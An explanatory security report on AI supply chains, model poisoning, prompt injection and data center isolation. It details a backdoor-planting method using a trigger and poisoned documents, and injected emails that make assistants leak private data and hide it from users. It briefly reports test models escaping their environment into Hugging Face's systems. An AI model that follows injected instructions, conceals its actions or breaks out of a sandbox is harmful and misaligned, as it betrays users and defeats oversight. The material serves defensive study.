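2. **Signature.** The software signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but cannot use that key to sign something else.
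3. **Identity.** The user needs to know whose public key it is. A publisher can post its key on its website and guard the private half for years. Alternatively, it can use Sigstore, a free service that checks a login and issues a certificate linking that account to a key that is valid for only a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log.
4. **Check at load time.** Just before loading the model, the user's computer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, verifies the signature and confirms that the signer is the one it expected. If any check fails, it refuses to load the model.

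The timing of the last step matters because a model may sit on a company's storage for months after someone downloads it, and an intruder could replace it there. Confirming the signer's name also matters because anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature from an unknown account provides very little assurance.

A second attack on LiteLLM showed that malware can carry a valid signature from the right publisher. After March, the project had tightened its release process with signed images, a private repository for releases, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on October 21, 2026, the company's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, in LiteLLM's words.

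Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a key that LiteLLM accidentally put in a public code repository in May. Staff soon noticed and removed the file from view, but never revoked the key (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter an internal system that ran AI agents, and found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The token carried all the owner's rights, although the agents needed it only to propose code changes. The attacker used it to obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

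On October 21 the attacker switched off protections on the code and pointed the release system at a repository called Berri-AI/litellm (the real one, BerriAI/litellm, has no hyphen). The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM normally required approval from the office laptop, but had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish bug fixes faster.

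PyPI quarantined the release after 1 hour and 44 minutes. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). About four and a half hours after the malware sent out its first victims' data, the attacker began testing whether stolen Amazon cloud keys gave access to AI models.

The signature correctly identified LiteLLM's release system, but it could not establish that the source code was LiteLLM's, that its engineers had approved the release, or that the program was safe to run. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived ones, so there is no longer a stored key to steal. An attacker who controls the release system could still sign malware.

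Signed models have the same limitation. If someone poisons a company's training data without its knowledge, the company will sign the resulting model, and every check in the four steps will pass.

### The 250-document experiment

A backdoor in a model is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can try to create one by publishing documents that pair the trigger with the behavior, hoping that a company will train a model on them. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find the backdoor.

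Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind until then.

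The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

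The researchers planted a harmless behavior: the model was meant to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. To make a poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text, added the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and followed it with 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

They then gave each model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, guessing the next token is about as hard as guessing among 50 equally likely options. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

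With 250 poisoned documents, the average rise at the end of training was above 200 for every size of model. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the true minimum may be lower than 250.

For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training data. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of the data would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

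The number of documents needed was "near-constant", but the models' responses still varied somewhat. In Anthropic's published results, the 600-million-parameter model was the slowest to learn the backdoor from 250 documents, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart. The extra clean text did not protect the larger models in either case, probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does not counteract what a model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

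Two further experiments suggest that the result extends beyond gibberish output. In the first, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The second experiment planted a harmful behavior during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model that already refused dangerous requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. An attacker would find it harder to tamper with fine-tuning data, however, because it often comes from hired contractors rather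 than the open web.

The danger to today's leading models remains uncertain after this experiment. They have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold at that size. Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. The main experiment also stopped before the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot, which might weaken a backdoor. When the team continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it.

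The team also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set. A real attacker has to get a company's web crawler to copy the pages and its filters to keep them. Anthropic argues that getting pages into the training set was always the main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text that AI developers take from Wikipedia.

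### What each defense would have stopped

The table gives a judgment on five common defenses against torchtriton, the March attack on LiteLLM and the gibberish backdoor.

| Defense | torchtriton | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private package mirror | Yes, if pip could not also search PyPI | Yes, if approval took longer than a few hours | No |
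| Component inventory | No, but it speeds up the cleanup | No, but it speeds up the cleanup | No, but it shows which models used the data |
| Provenance records | Yes, if the installer required PyTorch's record | Only if LiteLLM had already published such records | No, but they help trace the source |
| Isolation and screening of new data | No | No | Probably |

Pinning means naming the exact version of each package to install. A lock file does this for a whole program and also stores the hash of every package file. The hash is needed because an attacker can give a fake package any version number. If a developer had locked the genuine torchtriton, pip would have rejected the fake one from PyPI. However, few people pin a nightly build, since they install it to get the latest changes.

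The March attack on LiteLLM offers evidence for pinning. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run, was unaffected because it used pinned packages. Pinning the Trivy scanner to a known hash would probably have prevented the attack.

Pinned packages keep their known flaws until somebody updates them. To make updating safer, PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes pip ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been ample for both LiteLLM attacks but too short for torchtriton, which went unnoticed for five days. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets those through.

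For data, a hash only guarantees that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. That helps when a dataset is a list of web addresses and an attacker alters the pages later, but it doesn't detect documents that were poisoned before then.

A private mirror is a server inside the organization that holds approved copies of packages. It would have stopped the malicious torchtriton package only if it replaced PyPI. A company that added its mirror as an extra index alongside PyPI would have recreated the flaw the attacker exploited. Some mirrors also fetch any missing package from PyPI automatically, which lets in packages nobody has approved.

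After the attack on Microsoft's package, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended using mirrors and limiting the damage from any bad package that gets through. He told Help Net Security that builds should run in temporary environments, with credentials that expire within an hour and no outgoing connections except to approved addresses. To work against torchtriton, the restriction on connections would have had to cover DNS queries as well as web traffic.

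**Component inventories.** An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a product and its version. It should include packages that other packages brought in, because some victims of the March attack got LiteLLM only as part of another tool. LiteLLM had to publish scripts that searched old build logs for the two bad versions, which an organization with a current inventory could have found with a single query. The inventory should also cover models and datasets, like the asset inventory in the 2023 guidelines, and some organizations extend it to firmware and hardware.

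A provenance record, or attestation, is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. Requiring a record from PyTorch would have exposed the fake torchtriton package, but pip does not make this check by default. In March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM from outside its normal release system, and the missing record would have revealed the attack if users had been used to seeing one. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's attestation system only afterward.

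In October the attacker controlled LiteLLM's release system, but the build record for the Docker image still named the repository with the extra hyphen as its source, according to Help Net Security. A person skimming the record could easily have missed the hyphen, but an automatic comparison with the correct name could have blocked the image.

**Isolation and screening of data.** A company can hold new training data in a separate store until it has recorded each document's source, removed near-duplicates and run its filters. The poisoned documents in the experiment would be fairly easy to catch, since up to 900 random tokens in a row make a text highly unpredictable. A filter could also find the trigger by searching for rare strings that recur across many documents. Engineers could then train a small model on the new data and test it with each suspicious string. The experiment suggests this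 could work, because even the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues did not test any filter, so the "probably" in the table is an inference from the nature of the documents. Better-disguised poison would be harder to find. For example, a document that switches to fluent German after the trigger contains no gibberish, and the team cites other research in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data. A company with limited time for checking data should start with its fine-tuning sets, because they are usually small enough for people to read at least a large sample and because the team succeeded in planting harmful behavior at that stage.

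## Limiting what a deployed assistant can do: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Even if a company verifies every package and signature, its assistant may still follow instructions in a stranger's email. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers an employee's question by searching the emails and files the employee can open, then passing the relevant ones to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract private data from Copilot just by sending an employee an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

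*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email read like normal business text but contained instructions for an AI model. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search returned the email along with internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and put private details from those documents into a web address in its answer. To display the answer, the employee's program automatically contacted that address, sending the details to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

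Copilot had three safeguards against this kind of attack, each of which would have stopped a cruder attempt. A classifier checked for injected instructions but missed the carefully worded email. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed one form of link. A list restricted the sites from which Copilot could load content, but a Microsoft service on the list relayed the request to the attacker.

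Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on the standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or "high", according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on June 11. The company knew of no attacks on customers.

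### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

EchoLeak needed three things in one system: text from an outsider, access to private data, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, said he had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. For example, a public chatbot that reads strangers' messages can't leak private data if it has no access to any.

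The victim's employer may find it hard to detect data leaving through an assistant. In a related flaw called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request to that website came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own laptops and browsers might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no public evidence of victims.

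### Why the database cure does not carry over

Websites used to have a similar problem with databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and its program builds the database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor can type a name followed by a second command, and the database will run both commands. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in.

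The fix is to keep commands and data separate. The program sends a command with a blank in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and supplies the visitor's text only after the database has interpreted the command.

A language model has no such blank because it receives everything in one stream. Developers can label an email as data, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but it still might. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that there may never be a complete cure for prompt injection.

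He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has special permissions and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. In EchoLeak, Copilot could read internal files and the attacker could not. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check who is making the request, but a language model can't reliably do this.

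The NCSC therefore advises developers to limit the damage. They should assume that an attacker could use every tool the model has, and should restrict those tools with ordinary code. David C also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and another programmer, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. A stranger can't search the company's files, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

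### Training, filters and human approval

Many defenses try to make the model ignore injected instructions or to catch them before they do harm. Developers can train the model on examples of attacks, mark the untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after that text. They can also add a filter, usually a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The filter can run inside the assistant or at a gateway that inspects requests before they reach the model.

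These defenses often do well against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 of them against attackers who adapted to each defense. Some were meant to stop users from misusing a model, and the rest to stop prompt injection. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, although attack success rates for most had originally been reported as near zero.

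Attackers' success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. For two methods that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request, the rate rose from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent. Three of the four filters let through more than 90 percent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

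Unlike a stranger sending an email, the automated attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, could see the suspicion score the filter gave each attempt. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who got less feedback and still broke every defense they faced. The researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which is a fair reason to keep one as long as nothing important depends on it.

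Newer models resist injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

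Real attackers can keep trying, however. Anthropic tested an agent that operates a graphical interface and published the results in February 2026, VentureBeat reports. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had got through in 78.6 percent of cases without them and 57.1 percent with them.

Anthropic's later model Opus 5 did far better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. On a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

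The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison launched on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised the two best models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

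A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different model. But attackers can easily send email in bulk. If the 2.3 percent rate held in practice, an attacker who sent 15 injections to each of 1,000 companies would compromise about 23 of them.

A person can also be asked to approve risky actions. This works best when approvals are rare and the screen shows exactly what will happen, such as the recipient and full text of a message. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start approving everything. Users also can't rely on the assistant's account of what it did. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final reply also hid it from the user. The assistant's action logs would show the attack,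 but they are often too long for a person to check.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that limits what an injection can do even if a model follows it. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and one that processes untrusted text but has no tools.

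Suppose a user writes: "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting."

1. **Plan.** The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends him the reminder.
2. **Fetch.** A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the first model.
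3. **Extract.** The second model reads the email and looks for Bob's address. The program accepts only an email address from it, and the model cannot call any tools.
4. **Track.** The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so it treats the address as untrusted too.
5. **Check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a security policy. If the address is already on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

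An instruction in the email to forward all invoices would not change the plan, because the first model finished writing the plan before either model read the email. The email could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original two-model design had no defense against that, so CaMeL tracks the origin of data and checks it before acting.

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 user tasks and 70 tools. Pairing each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design completed 59 but let some attacks succeed. The SecureClaw team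 had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, and it had an interest in the outcome.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) saw the same tradeoff when they tested CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus*. With its security policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful. With the policies off, 138 of 141 injections in one set of trials succeeded. The fixed plan alone is not enough, so somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which is a lot to ask of ordinary users.

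The fixed plan itself also prevents agents from completing some tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with the policies off, on tasks in which several agents work together to manage industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the program was complete before the model had seen any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, which the plan then used.

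Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In their example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database has no effect on the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator pastes the summary, which contains the instruction, into its request. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to the attacker. The team fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, as a careful program does when it queries a database. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. In the industrial test,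 the fix lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

No design of this kind can make every request safe. If a user asks an assistant to pay a bill according to the instructions in a document, whoever writes the document decides where the money goes. The CaMeL team recorded a successful attack like this in its own tests and considered it outside the design's threat model.

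### Redesigning an email assistant

A small company may not have the staff to run a system like CaMeL, but it can still remove one of the three ingredients. Consider a sales manager whose assistant can search her mailbox and the company's files, look things up on the web, and send messages. A customer emails her a hidden instruction to find the lowest price the company has offered anyone and send it to him. The company wants to keep that price from leaking even if the model follows the instruction.

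The engineers first list every way data can leave. The assistant could send a message, forward mail, invite an outsider to a meeting, open a web page whose address contains the data, show an image from an outside site, or save a file in a folder shared with customers. The engineers then split the assistant into two kinds of session that share no memory.

In a **reading session**, the model can search all of the manager's mail and files but cannot send or change anything. The mail and file servers enforce this limit by giving the session a read-only account, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. The assistant's software runs in an isolated environment that can connect only to those servers and the model's supplier. The manager's screen shows answers as plain text, with buttons that open the original messages, and loads nothing from outside.

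A **drafting session** starts when she clicks "reply" to a customer. It contains only the messages that this customer has sent or received, plus whatever she types. Ordinary code selects the messages and fills in the customer's address, and she sends the draft herself. If a hidden instruction takes over the session, the model has no other customer's prices to put in the draft. Her own instructions could still leak. If she types "offer 10 percent, but we can go to 15" and sends the draft without reading it, the customer could learn about the 15 percent.

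The customer's email arrives, and the manager asks a reading session what needs her attention. The model may well follow the hidden instruction and look up the lowest price, but it can show the price only to the manager, who is allowed to see it.

The redesign has a price for the user:

| Task | After the redesign | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sending and forwarding | She sends every message herself | Automatic replies while she is away |
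| Replying with internal information | She finds the figure in a reading session and copies it into the draft | Replies that draw on all her files in one step |
| Web searches | A separate session with no access to mail or files | Comparing a supplier's quote with prices online in one request |
| Links and images in answers | Plain text and buttons for original messages | Clickable links and charts from outside sites |
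| Meetings with customers | The assistant suggests times and she sends the invitation | Automatic scheduling |
| Memory | Each session starts empty | An assistant that remembers her preferences |

The company can test this design without knowing which prompt injections work. Its engineers replace the model with a hostile script that tries every tool and puts private data in every answer. If any of that data reaches an outside server, the design has a flaw. As with the hospital's permission checks, the result doesn't depend on how the model responds to a particular wording.

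The isolated environment also has to contain a capable agent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's internal systems, according to Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

Even if the isolation holds, an injection can make the assistant give the manager a false answer. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The manager's assistant can no longer mark messages as read, but it could still leave out the deadline or report the wrong bank account for a payment. When a mistake would be serious, she needs to open the original message, and for a new bank account she should also call the supplier on a number she already has.

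## How the computers in an AI data center are separated and managed: NIST's 2026 draft

The hospital's records assistant and the sales manager's email assistant both send text to a model in a data center. Whoever controls the computers there can read that text, copy the model or change its answers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the layout of such a facility and the threats to it. NIST released it on July 27, 2026 as a draft of Special Publication 800-239 and took comments until September 25.

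The draft builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, divided a supercomputer into four zones. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues published an overlay that adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalog to supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson keep the four zones but change what happens in them.

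| Zone | What it contains | What an intruder there might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login services, the gateway that receives requests for models, machines that move datasets in and out | Customers' questions and answers, staff logins |
| Management | The job scheduler, user accounts, machine settings, monitoring and logs | Every machine in the other zones |
| Computing | Servers full of accelerators and the fast networks that join them | Weights and customers' text in memory |
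| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished weights, databases | Complete copies of a model |

### One request and one training job

Suppose the hospital's model supplier rents its servers from a cloud company. When a nurse asks which antibiotics a patient has reacted to, the hospital's software sends her question and the relevant passages to a gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks the hospital's credentials, counts the request against a limit, may filter the text, and picks a server in the computing zone. That server loaded the weights from the storage zone when it started, so it can begin at once. Its accelerators write the answer one token at a time and keep intermediate results in their own memory to avoid recalculating them. The answer then goes back through the gateway. The management zone collects log entries and measurements throughout.

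By then the patient's passages have been in the memory of the gateway and the accelerators, and possibly in a log. Encryption between the hospital and the data center does not protect them in any of those places, because ordinary servers need readable text.

A training job lasts much longer. One of the supplier's researchers logs in through the access zone and submits the job to the scheduler in the management zone, which might reserve 4,000 accelerators for six weeks. The storage zone feeds the accelerators text. After each step, they exchange gradients, which indicate how to change the weights, and combine them before continuing. They also save checkpoints regularly, because in a facility of this size some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour. When a server fails, the job loses only the work since the last checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to approve the finished model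 before it goes into service.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used security standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that the standards don't sufficiently cover who may read or change checkpoints, even though each checkpoint is a copy of the model. It recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as administrators' systems.

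### How it differs from a supercomputer

An AI data center's access zone handles far more work and is far more exposed than a scientific supercomputer's. The supercomputer mostly runs simulations for researchers the operator knows by name, while the data center may answer requests from anyone with an account and constantly exchanges data with outside systems.

AI data centers also pack more accelerators into each rack than supercomputers do, and they calculate with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, where scientists often need 32 or 64 bits. They keep most raw data in object storage, where programs write and read whole objects instead of using files and folders. Many of them start and move programs with Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, while supercomputers more often use a scheduler called Slurm. Guo and Tomlinson add that the newest AI sites are much larger than the leading supercomputers,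 and that their size makes faults and intrusions harder to find.

### Below the operating system

A typical server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on its main circuit board with its own processor and software. Administrators connect to BMCs over a separate management network, so they can manage thousands of servers remotely. They can read temperatures and power draw, switch a server off and on, change its startup settings and install new firmware (the software stored in a device's own chips), even when the server's operating system has crashed.

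An intruder who takes over a BMC gets the same abilities, and security software in the operating system may not detect the intrusion. Guo and Tomlinson cite Nvidia research on BMCs, which found leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that gave full remote access, and ways to move from the BMC into the server. The management network connects many BMCs, so one break-in can spread across a cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore puts this network in the most sensitive class, "Tier-0", and advises operators to isolate it and vet their firmware suppliers.

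Firmware is a good place to hide malicious code because it runs first when a server starts. This firmware, today usually a type called UEFI, prepares the hardware and then loads the operating system from a disk. Much of it is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk doesn't change that chip, so malicious code in it will run at the next start and can infect the new system. Network cards, accelerators and storage controllers have their own firmware, which can hide malicious code in the same way.

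Some cloud companies rent out "bare metal", meaning a whole server with none of the company's software between the tenant and the hardware. A malicious tenant could install an implant, end the rental and wait for the next customer. Guo and Tomlinson say UEFI attacks become feasible in an AI data center by two routes, bare-metal rental and BMC attacks.

The usual response is a chain of checks at startup:

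1. A hardware root of trust runs first. This is a chip, or a piece of permanent code in a chip, that an attacker cannot rewrite.
2. It verifies the signature on the firmware. If the check fails, the server refuses to start or restores a good copy.
3. The firmware verifies the program that loads the operating system. This step is called secure boot.
4. That program verifies the core of the operating system before running it.

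Secure boot on its own begins at step 3, so an implant in the firmware could skip the check. The root of trust closes that gap, but malicious code may still carry a valid signature, as with LiteLLM in October. An attacker may also install an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw unless the hardware blocks earlier versions. The checks happen only at startup, and a server running a training job may not restart for weeks.

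### Three parties who don't trust each other

In the nurse's case, the hospital wants to keep its patients' data private. The supplier wants to keep its weights from the cloud company and other tenants. The cloud company must stop tenants' code from attacking its machines, but if it could inspect everything they run, it could also read the patient's passages and copy the weights. Guo and Tomlinson call this conflict a three-way "trust dilemma". One technology they suggest is confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-protected area meant to be unreadable to the operator. This would help the hospital and the supplier but leave the cloud company with less to inspect.

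The dilemma is worst where tenants share hardware. They may take turns on one accelerator, each use a fixed part of it, or have separate accelerators in the same server. If the operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory between turns, the next tenant may find data left by the last one. A tenant can also slow others down by overusing a shared resource, or use timing to infer what they are doing.

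Much of this separation depends on containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine, but all the containers on a server normally share one operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program has to break through an additional layer to escape.

In May 2025, researchers from Wiz reported a serious flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to Nvidia's accelerators in many cloud services. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit runs a helper program with full control of the host machine when setting up a container. The helper accepted some settings from the container, so whoever built the container could make the helper run their code. The build file for a malicious container needed only three lines. On a shared server, the attacker could have stolen or altered every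 other customer's data and models.

The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Nvidia announced it on July 15, 2025, with a fix in version 1.17.8 and a way for users who couldn't update immediately to turn off the vulnerable feature. MITRE's public catalog of security flaws includes a CISA assessment of this one, dated July 18, that listed no known exploitation.

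Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit in 2024, and another flaw appeared in July 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) scores the 2026 flaw 8.5. It let an attacker exploit the brief interval between when the toolkit checks something and when it uses it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the flaw affected versions through 1.19.0, and version 1.19.1 fixes it. Prompt updates are necessary, but these repeated flaws also support Wiz's more general advice to treat containers as a weak barrier and put at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants.

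### Flipping bits in a neighbor's memory

An attacker can sometimes change another tenant's data without breaking out of their own isolated environment. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker reads one row repeatedly, which drains charge from nearby rows and can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Memory chips recharge every row many times a second, so the attacker has to change a bit before the next recharge. Some chips also detect heavily used rows and recharge their neighbors early.

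In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They found that the memory's built-in defense could track only 16 rows in each bank, so they hammered more rows than that at once. They tested four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped.

The team then used the flips on five image-recognition models with weights stored as 16-bit numbers. Changing one particular bit in that format from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A single flip of that bit cut one model's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent, and all five models ended up at roughly the level of random guessing. Two of the four flips tested hit that bit, while the other two changed the weights slightly and did almost no harm.

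These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. For one of the flips, however, eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by more than 99 percent on average. The attacker also had to take turns with the victim on the same card and get the victim's data placed next to the attacker's. The same method produced no flips on an Nvidia A100, a data center accelerator, or on an RTX 3080.

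The attack worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the card correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000, it took up about 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Nvidia recommended switching it on.

A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), from the same university, defeated that fix in *GPUThor*. They hit the target rows much harder than the decoy rows that distract the card's defense. With ECC off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block, which is more than ECC can repair.

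The team could switch ECC on for only one card, an A6000. The attack caused an uncorrectable error on that card about once an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until a reset. After four days of preparation, the team could also take full control of the host computer in about two minutes. A double flip was enough if the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. The takeover worked even with the IOMMU on if the team used a triple flip, which ECC wrongly corrected without reporting an error.

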